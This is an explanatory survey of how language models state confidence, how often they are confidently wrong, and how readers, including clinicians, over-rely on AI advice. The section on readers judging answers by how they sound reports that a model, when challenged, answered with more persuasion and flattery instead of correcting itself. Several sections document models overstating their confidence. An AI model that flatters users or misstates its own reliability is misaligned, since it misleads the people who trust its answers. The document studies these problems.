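A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass along as it processes text. Researchers collect activations from questions whose answers they can check, then fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts whether the model will be right. Once trained, a probe takes little compute to run. But it requires checked examples and access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use one on a commercial model they reach only over the internet.

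### Agreement cannot expose an error that the model repeats

Repeated sampling estimates how often a model gives each answer. Suppose a model replies "31 January" 97 percent of the time to two questions, one where that date is right and one where it is wrong. For either question, ten samples have a 74 percent chance of all agreeing. A hundred thousand samples would estimate the 97 percent more precisely but still wouldn't distinguish the two questions, because sampling doesn't check the answers against the tax authority's calendar. The 2024 *Nature* paper describes a method for catching wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from sample to sample, and excludes errors that a model repeats because it learned them from faulty text.

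Faulty text isn't the only source of repeated errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the model could answer. A model counted as knowing an answer if it gave it in all six attempts. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each in a base version and one post-trained to follow instructions, on short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

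The researchers then asked the same questions with different introductions, such as an ordinary request for help or an instruction to be accurate. With these two introductions, the base models wrongly answered between 4 and 12 percent of the questions whose answers they knew. For example, Llama first correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the arctic fox when told to be truthful.

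Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. Depending on the model, the measure and the question set, 9 to 43 percent of the errors on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly were made with high certainty. These high-certainty errors also tended to recur when the introduction changed. For base Mistral on Natural Questions, measured by first-token probability, they overlapped by 41 percent on average between two kinds of introduction, compared with 14 percent for random sets of errors of the same size.

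The range of 9 to 43 percent is a share of only those cases where a model knows the answer but gets it wrong. If a model knows 10,000 answers, gets 700 of them wrong under a new introduction and is highly certain in a quarter of those cases, it makes 175 confident errors. The cut-off for "high certainty" can also be low, because the researchers chose whichever value best separated right answers from wrong ones. In an earlier paper on the same phenomenon, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), the cut-off for base Mistral's first-token probability was only 0.5 in one setting, and about 20 percent of the errors lay above it. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, about 20 percent lay above 0.9, which fits the evidence that post-training can worsen calibration.

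Simhi and colleagues then tested whether existing methods would catch these errors. Methods that have the model abstain when its certainty is low did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on the high-certainty ones. Probes lost less of their accuracy. A probe trained on extra examples of high-certainty errors did best, beating the other methods by 1 to 5 percent, though it still missed some.

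### The model's internal estimate and the number it states

If a probe can spot errors that other signals miss, the network must contain information about its own reliability that doesn't reach the user. Miao and Ungar compared this information with the confidence a model states. They had a model answer each question 50 times and took the share of right answers as its success rate. They fitted a probe to predict this rate from the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. In the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 2.5, the probe's output correlated with the success rate at *r* = 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

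Miao and Ungar fitted another probe to predict the confidence that the model would state if asked only to rate itself. Each probe is a list of weights, which defines a direction in the space of activations. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles in every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means exactly at right angles and 1 means the directions coincide. They also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, in case a single direction missed something. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees or so between random sets.

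The two estimates therefore rely on largely separate features of the network. Stated confidence may still be related to accuracy, because separate features can rise and fall together from question to question. The relationship also depends on how one asks the model. Miao and Ungar calculated the difference between the model's average activations at high and low stated confidence, did the same for high and low accuracy, and compared the two differences. They pointed in slightly similar directions when the model only rated its confidence, with a cosine of up to 0.26, but in partly opposite directions when it also solved the problem in the same reply, with a cosine as low as −0.63.

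Miao and Ungar used these findings to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, the probe supplies a target, say 40 percent. The software adds a multiple of the "confidence direction" to the model's activations, chosen so that the model states about 40 percent on average. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral, from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen.

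The researchers conclude that models have the information they need and fail to express it. The experiment supports this for information about a question's difficulty. But the probe predicts how often the model will solve a question, so it assigns the same confidence to every answer to that question, right or wrong. It also explained only 55 percent of the variation in success rates on new questions. The corrected figures are averages of 50 replies per question, which would take a lot of computation in daily use. A developer with access to the activations could show users the probe's estimate instead of the model's stated confidence.

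### Leading models vary widely

The best evidence on stated confidence in commercial systems comes from ffrench-Constant and colleagues. They tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, with 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered the full set three times.

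Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than a random guesser who always reports 25 percent confidence, which would score 0.1875. The table shows seven of the models and a human volunteer. Its fourth column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the Brier score of a system that has the same accuracy and reports that accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

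| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with a fixed confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
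| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.1 was right two thirds of the time but still lost to a random guesser that was right only a quarter of the time, because the model overstated its confidence and the guesser did not. Its stated confidence was still useful, since a fixed score would have done worse. The varying scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were no better than a constant. Flash-Lite mostly stated either about 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent.

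The best models tend to be underconfident. Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was lower than its accuracy in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, strong models usually gave a confidence of 25 percent but were right more often than that, perhaps because the wrong options were a little too easy to rule out. An organisation that reviews doubtful answers will do extra work with an underconfident model but miss few errors.

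The human result is weak evidence about people in general because it comes from one volunteer, who answered all 200 questions in a single session with internet access and one minute per question.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair adjusts the model's scores without changing the model. Temperature scaling, which the 2017 calibration study by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized, divides every raw score by a number *T* before the softmax. With two categories and a gap of 5 between their raw scores, the confidence is 99.3 percent at *T* = 1, 92.4 percent at *T* = 2 and 84.1 percent at *T* = 3. The developer chooses the *T* that best fits checked examples the model has not trained on.

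A single temperature never changes which category comes first, so accuracy stays the same. With two categories, it also leaves the order of answers by confidence unchanged. The overconfident system in the earlier example marked 8,000 answers "98 percent", although only 90 percent of them were right. Recalibration would correct the label to 90 percent. The corrected label is useful and might lead the organisation to review more answers, but the 800 errors and 7,200 right answers would still share one score.

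Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to repair a language model's stated confidence, using five sets of factual questions, in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*.

| Repair | Exactly right | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| One temperature for all questions | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Temperature adapted to each input | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
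| Fine-tuning on graded confidence targets | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Fine-tuning on four confidence levels | 22.4% | 0.204 | 8.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with a scoring rule | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Temperature scaling roughly halved the ECE, but most wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5. The temperature, *T*, also depends on the examples used to fit it. If a hospital changes its scanner, *T* stays the same, and someone has to collect new examples with known diagnoses to check whether it still fits.

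### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose a classifier has 999 labelled examples that it was not trained on. For each example, the method computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a higher value means a worse prediction. The 900th smallest value becomes the threshold. For a new input, the method computes the same value for every possible label and includes each label whose value does not exceed the threshold.

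If the new input comes from the same source as the 999 examples, the value of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It has a 90 percent chance of landing in the first 900, and whenever it does, the set contains the correct label. In general, with *n* examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the value in place ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and the set *C*(*X*) for an input *X* contains the correct label *Y* with probability

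$$\Pr\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The argument assumes nothing about the classifier, which may be badly overconfident. A poor classifier just produces larger sets.

But the guarantee is an average over all inputs, so a subgroup can fare much worse. Suppose a tax service handles 10,000 questions, 9,000 from employees and 1,000 from people with foreign income. Its sets contain the correct deadline for 94 percent of the employees and 54 percent of the others. Together that is 9,000 of the 10,000 questions (8,460 plus 540), which meets the promised 90 percent, even though nearly half of the people with foreign income receive a set without the correct deadline. The service can calculate a separate threshold for them only if it has noticed the problem and has enough checked answers from that group.

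The guarantee doesn't hold separately for the sets that look most certain, those with only one label, either. More than 10 percent of them can be wrong if larger sets, which miss less often, bring the average back up to 90 percent. A change in tax law also breaks the assumption that old and new questions come from the same source, so the 90 percent guarantee no longer applies.

Free text adds a difficulty because it has no fixed list of possible answers. Developers can instead build the set by sampling the model's answers repeatedly. But if the model writes "31 January" every time, 31 October never becomes a candidate, so no threshold can put it in the set.

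### Training a model to state better numbers

Guo, Gu and colleagues got their best result by changing what the model learns. They used reinforcement learning in which the model answers a question, states a confidence *p* and receives a reward of 2*p* − *p*² if the answer is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, with an extra point for being right, so the model again maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *q*, the expected reward is *q*², so improving the answers also raises the reward. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right receives 0.36 on average if it states 60 percent and 0.20 if it states 100 percent.

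In the main calibration test, the training cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5 to 35.8 percent. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A fixed confidence equal to the new accuracy would score 0.230, so the confidence scores after training help separate right answers from wrong ones. The ECE before training may have been higher than 0.383, because the study also reports an "overconfidence gap" of 0.523 before training. If this is the usual average excess of confidence over accuracy, the ECE on the same answers must be at least as large.

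Guo and colleagues also found that the training hardly changed the model's internal representations and mainly affected the point where the model writes the confidence digit. That agrees with Miao and Ungar's view that much of the information already exists inside the model. Some overconfidence remained, and the amount depends on the measure. In the comparison of repairs, 3.2 percent of the trained model's wrong answers had a confidence above 0.5. In a separate breakdown of errors from the same study, 34.9 percent were classed as overconfident, down from 92.4 percent.

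Wang and colleagues tested whether such training carries over to new kinds of questions. One method they examined, RLCR, uses the same reward in a different notation. After they trained Qwen3 8B with it on mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.145 on mathematics benchmarks and from 0.469 to 0.312 on general benchmarks, which included trivia and reading comprehension. The trained model was therefore still badly calibrated outside mathematics. Within mathematics, its confidence also adjusted too little to difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

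Wang and colleagues trace this to the few high numbers that models favour before training starts. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards for what it tries. Let π<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability that the model states the confidence value *c<sub>i</sub>*, η<sub>*i*</sub> the raw score behind that probability, *u<sub>i</sub>* the expected reward for stating the value and *J* the average reward over all values. The push on the raw score is then

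$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If the model states 40 percent only once in a thousand attempts, training pushes it towards 40 percent a thousandth as strongly as it otherwise would, even on questions where 40 percent is exactly right. In one training run, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise, which suggests that the model mainly lowered its overall confidence. The final averages are slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics compared with 0.72 for the untrained model.

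One remedy is to fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.7 for the right ones and 0.2 for the wrong ones. The training set contains equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model learns to state low confidence as well as high. After this fine-tuning, RLCR reached an expected calibration error of 0.086 on mathematics and 0.182 on the general benchmarks. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions narrowed but did not close.

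### Rewarding "I don't know"

A developer can also train the model to abstain instead of relying on a confidence score, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for grading. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward *r* for "I don't know". If *p* is the chance of being right, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so it beats abstaining only when *p* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. They trained IBM's Granite 3.3, with 2 billion parameters, and Qwen 3, with 4 billion, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

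| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance needed to answer | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

Without training or an option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5 percent right and 32.5 percent wrong. A reward of 0.3 cut wrong answers by 22 percentage points and right answers by 19.5. When the trained model answered, it was right 82 percent of the time. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does. A patient is probably better off with the trained model, while a student practising for the exam may prefer the untrained one.

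Granite's reward could explain why it came to abstain on every question. Before training, it was right about 47 percent of the time. If it cannot distinguish the questions it finds easy from those it finds hard, its best estimate of being right is 47 percent on every question. That is below the 65 percent needed for answering to bring more reward than abstaining, so it gets the most reward by never answering. Rewarding abstention helps only a model that can already make this distinction to some extent.

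The test set had only about 100 questions, so the margin of error is roughly 6 points either way for Qwen's 10.3 percent and 10 points for its 48 percent. The method also worked poorly when Jha and colleagues applied it to open-ended mathematics. The untrained Granite abstained in 0.03 percent of cases, and after training it did not abstain at all. Wang and colleagues describe this obstacle, in which a reward cannot reinforce a reply that the model almost never gives. Fine-tuning Granite first on medical questions, with 30 percent of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know", avoided this problem. It cut wrong answers from 50 to 26 percent, but right answers also fell, from 50 to 35 percent.

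A system can also search for information when it is unsure. Guo, Gu and colleagues trained a model to insert a marker into its reasoning when it seemed unsure of a fact. They gave the highest reward to right answers without a marker and the lowest to wrong answers without one. Using the marker together with a probe, the system ran a document search on 88 percent of the questions that the model got wrong, compared with 15 percent before training. In a separate test, the version trained to state its confidence searched on 48 percent of the questions and got 41.6 percent exactly right, while a system that searched every time got 28.4 percent. The trained model also answers better without searching, so not all of the gain comes from choosing when to search. Searching can supply missing facts, but a search triggered by doubt doesn't help when the model makes an error without any sign of doubt.

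### From small models to the strongest ones

The experiments with probes and training used small open models, mostly with 2 to 9 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the network and can't afford to retrain a very large one. Miao and Ungar say their result may not hold for larger models. The near-orthogonality of accuracy and stated confidence could be specific to small networks, and only the companies that own the leading models can check.

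The evidence on model size is mixed. Simhi and colleagues compared the 27-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and found that the larger model was at least as certain when it was wrong. Among the commercial systems that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, larger models had better (lower) Brier scores than smaller models of the same generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse, at 0.121, at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer release, did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models.

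The best commercial models therefore don't show the heavy overconfidence of small ones, at least when they choose among four options and have to state their confidence as a number. The methods, however, have the same limits in models of any size. Agreement measures only consistency, and a conformal guarantee holds only on average. Training might work better in a large model that can already tell what it knows, but the studies that used a scoring rule or a reward for abstention have not tested this. Commercial users also don't work under benchmark conditions. The tax adviser asks open questions, often about rules that have changed since the model was trained, and she rarely asks for a percentage.

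## How often are systems in use confidently wrong, and do people notice?

Leading models have wrongly answered at least a third of the questions on a hard factual test, while OpenAI has put the error rate for claims in everyday ChatGPT conversations near 1 percent. These figures are compatible because they come from very different questions. The harm these errors do depends partly on whether readers catch them. In experiments, readers often fail to, even when they are doctors judging cases in their own field.

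### A benchmark that counts wrong guesses

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial and open models, runs a benchmark that separates wrong answers from abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or dropped ambiguous ones. The firm also tried each question on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard.

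The answers are short and exact. One, for example, is the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The models have no documents or search tool, and they are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades the replies.

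If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions, the benchmark's hallucination rate is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. The formula leaves out correct answers, so a model can improve and still get a worse rate. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 50 percent. A successor that answers 70 correctly and 21 wrongly, and declines 9, makes fewer errors, but its rate is 70 percent.

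The headline score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index and now calls the net score, covers all the questions:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50 percent in Kalai and colleagues' grading proposal. But the instructions only tell the model to be "confident" and do not state that target. Two models that estimate their own accuracy equally well could therefore score differently because one treats "confident" as 50 percent and the other as 90 percent.

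### From the hallucination rate to the share of wrong answers

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, has an accuracy of 57 percent and a hallucination rate of 86 percent. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model doesn't get right. Out of 100 questions, it answers 57 correctly and 37 wrongly (86 percent of the remaining 43), and declines or only partly answers 6. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is 20.

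*GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark*, on the news site Live in the Future, divides 86 by 57 instead and concludes that the model gives 1.51 false answers for every correct one. But the 86 percent is a share of the 43 questions in every 100 that the model did not answer correctly, while the 57 percent is a share of all 100. The model therefore gives 37 false answers for every 57 correct ones, a ratio of about 0.65. The site makes the same mistake for two rival models and lists the accuracy of each as about 57 percent. That number matches their scores on a different index, and Artificial Analysis' announcement does not report their accuracy.

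The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. The sign ≈ marks figures calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 26% | ≈ 22% | ≈ −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | ≈ 49% | ≈ −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | ≈ 49% | ≈ 31% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | 86% | ≈ 37% | ≈ 20 |
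| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | ≈ 69% | ≈ 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | ≈ 59% | 11% | ≈ 5% | 54 |

The last two rows come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68 percent, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. When the models give an answer, it is wrong about 24 percent of the time for Fable and 7 percent for Carbon, leaving partial answers aside. For GPT-5.5 on the older version, the figure is 39 percent.

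A low hallucination rate can also mean that a model rarely answers, since a program that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the new table, at 4 percent, but it is not among the top three by net score, which implies that it gets fewer than half of the questions right. In the September table for the first version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1 percent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that is a poor source of facts.

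The scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a program that always abstained would get. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by 4 points, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing right answers with abstentions. GPT-5.5 had reached 57 percent accuracy in April largely through better factual recall, with only a modest improvement in hallucination.

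Scores from the two versions are not comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result, though the models have not changed.

The benchmark tests how a model behaves near the limits of its knowledge. It doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use, because Artificial Analysis chose difficult questions and because many commercial assistants can search the web. Performance also varied by subject, and models from three companies led the six fields, so a law firm should find the law results more useful than the total score. The grader does not record how sure a reply sounds. It reserves "not attempted" for replies that give no answer, so a hedged "possibly 28.0" would presumably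 count as incorrect. The wrong answers are still a fair approximation of confident errors, since the model was told to answer only when confident.

### Developers' own figures and an audit of news answers

Aigazine, an AI news site, reports figures from OpenAI's tests of three generations of models on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access looked for false claims.

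| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The second column of figures matters more to readers because they receive whole responses, and small error rates per claim add up. If each claim has a 0.8 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a response with seven claims has a 5.5 percent chance of containing at least one error. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so GPT-5.2 made 34 percent fewer major errors than GPT-5.1 but only 21 percent fewer than GPT-5.

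These percentages come from the company that sells the models, and they depend on an automated grader that may miss errors or flag true claims. They are also a poor guide to errors on rare subjects, which seldom come up in typical conversations. But only a developer, not an outside tester like Artificial Analysis, can draw prompts that resemble its users' real ones.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview concern harder questions. According to hugobowne's summary of the company's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model correctly answered 70.2 percent of the questions on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8 percent on AA-Omniscience. Between none and 29 percent of its replies on AA-Omniscience could be wrong, depending on how often it abstained. The card does report the share of wrong answers on a set of questions in 12 languages,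 built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. That share was 12.1 percent, the lowest of the models compared.

In an audit, people check the answers of a finished product. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published one in 2025, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages, and rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. This figure covers every kind of problem, although it has been widely quoted as an error rate. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 31 percent of the answers had serious ones, such as missing or misleading attributions. Major accuracy problems, including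 invented details and outdated information, affected 20 percent.

Even 20 percent is far above OpenAI's figure for responses with a major error. The journalists knew the stories they asked about, and some had reported them, so they could spot mistakes that an automated grader would miss. News also changes daily, which makes outdated answers more likely. The audit tested the assistants of mid-2025 on questions that broadcasters chose, so it doesn't establish the error rate for 2026 models or other subjects. It shows that web access had not solved the problem, since these assistants could search for the articles they misreported.

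### Readers judge an answer by how it sounds

The journalists were looking for errors. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues instead showed people a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, and asked them to rate the chance that the answer was right. The questions came from an academic multiple-choice test and a trivia collection, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

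The researchers compared these ratings with the models' computed probabilities. Participants overestimated how often the models were right (a calibration gap), and their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did (a discrimination gap). Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the extra text did not make the answer more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then rewrote the explanations to express low, medium or high certainty, depending on the computed probability. Both gaps narrowed, though a wrong answer with a high computed probability would still be worded with high certainty.

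Phrasing also affects how much people rely on AI answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine that gave AI-written answers. When the answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, mainly because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect in the same direction, which was not statistically significant.

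Arguing with the system is a less promising way to find its errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that when professionals at Boston Consulting Group challenged a generative model's output in a Harvard study, the model often responded with more persuasion, including flattery, instead of correcting itself. A user who takes a firm reply as confirmation would then be more confident in the error.

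### Explanations and expertise give limited protection

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues found that explaining an AI's advice made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, or solved reasoning problems from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the advice and its confidence score did not improve their results further.

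Several trials have deliberately given bad advice to clinicians, who know much more about the subject than these participants. Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. The loss was 9.1 points when clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model, but that improvement could be due to chance.

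Experience made a large difference in mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch, Xue Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
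| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All three groups did similarly well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted them about twice as often as the others, but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. Part of the drop in accuracy may be due to harder images, but the small size of the study's groups is a bigger concern.

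*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had at least 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Both groups worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, but for one group the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 to 21.

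The doctors did not have to consult the recommendations, so any who were misled had chosen to look at them. The trial was small and used written cases, so the doctors had no patient to examine and no colleague to ask. Because no group worked without AI, the trial shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether those given wrong advice would have done better alone. The US trial had a baseline without AI, and its clinicians did worse with the biased model than without any model.

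### Designs that make people check

Some changes to how people receive advice reduce overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice that they could have rejected. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants. Their designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt the habit of accepting a suggestion at once. For example, a person had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would probably drop them.

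Explanations can also help when they make an AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. People relied less on bad advice when a maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong path easy to see, or when a correct answer paid more. A language model's argument about a medieval treaty doesn't make checking easier in this way, because checking the argument can take as long as looking up the treaty.

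*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), an experiment with 308 participants, fits that account. Explanations from a language model increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal's study four years earlier. But participants relied less on wrong answers when the reply included sices or when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check a source quickly and spot a contradiction without outside knowledge. A link to the tax authority's calendar would help the tax adviser, provided she opened it. Citations that nobody opens can make an answer look better supported than it is, and lawyers have filed invented citations in court.

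### Do people check less when errors are rare?

Axios suggests, without giving data, that people might stop checking AI altogether if it is right often enough. Older research on attention supports part of this. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

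If readers of AI answers behaved the same way, they would miss a larger share of errors as errors became rarer, but fewer errors in total. In 10,000 answers, they would miss 160 of 1,000 errors (16 percent) at an error rate of 10 percent, and 30 of 100 (30 percent) at an error rate of 1 percent.

Unlike the people in the experiment, a chatbot user can stop checking for errors. At an error rate of 1 percent, a user who checks nothing misses all 100 errors, which is still fewer than the 160 missed with checking at 10 percent. But if the error rate falls only from 10 to 5 percent and the user stops checking, unnoticed errors rise from 160 to 500. A more reliable system can thus leave its users worse off if the improvement is large enough to win their trust but too small to make up for the lost checks. People may also use a system they trust for more questions and more serious ones, which would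 increase the harm further.

Searching a picture differs from checking a fact, so these miss rates can't be applied directly to fact-checking. People can also rely too much on a system that is often wrong. In the mammography experiment, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and most radiologists followed them anyway, perhaps because the first ten had been right.

How often errors occur may also matter less than whether anyone cares about them. Axios cites a March 2026 paper which found that when service workers failed to check AI-generated content, the main reason was that nobody in their organisation paid attention to the errors. Checking can take as much time as the tool saved, and a worker whose employer counts only finished tasks has little reason to do it.

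## Can an explanation show why the model gave the wrong answer?

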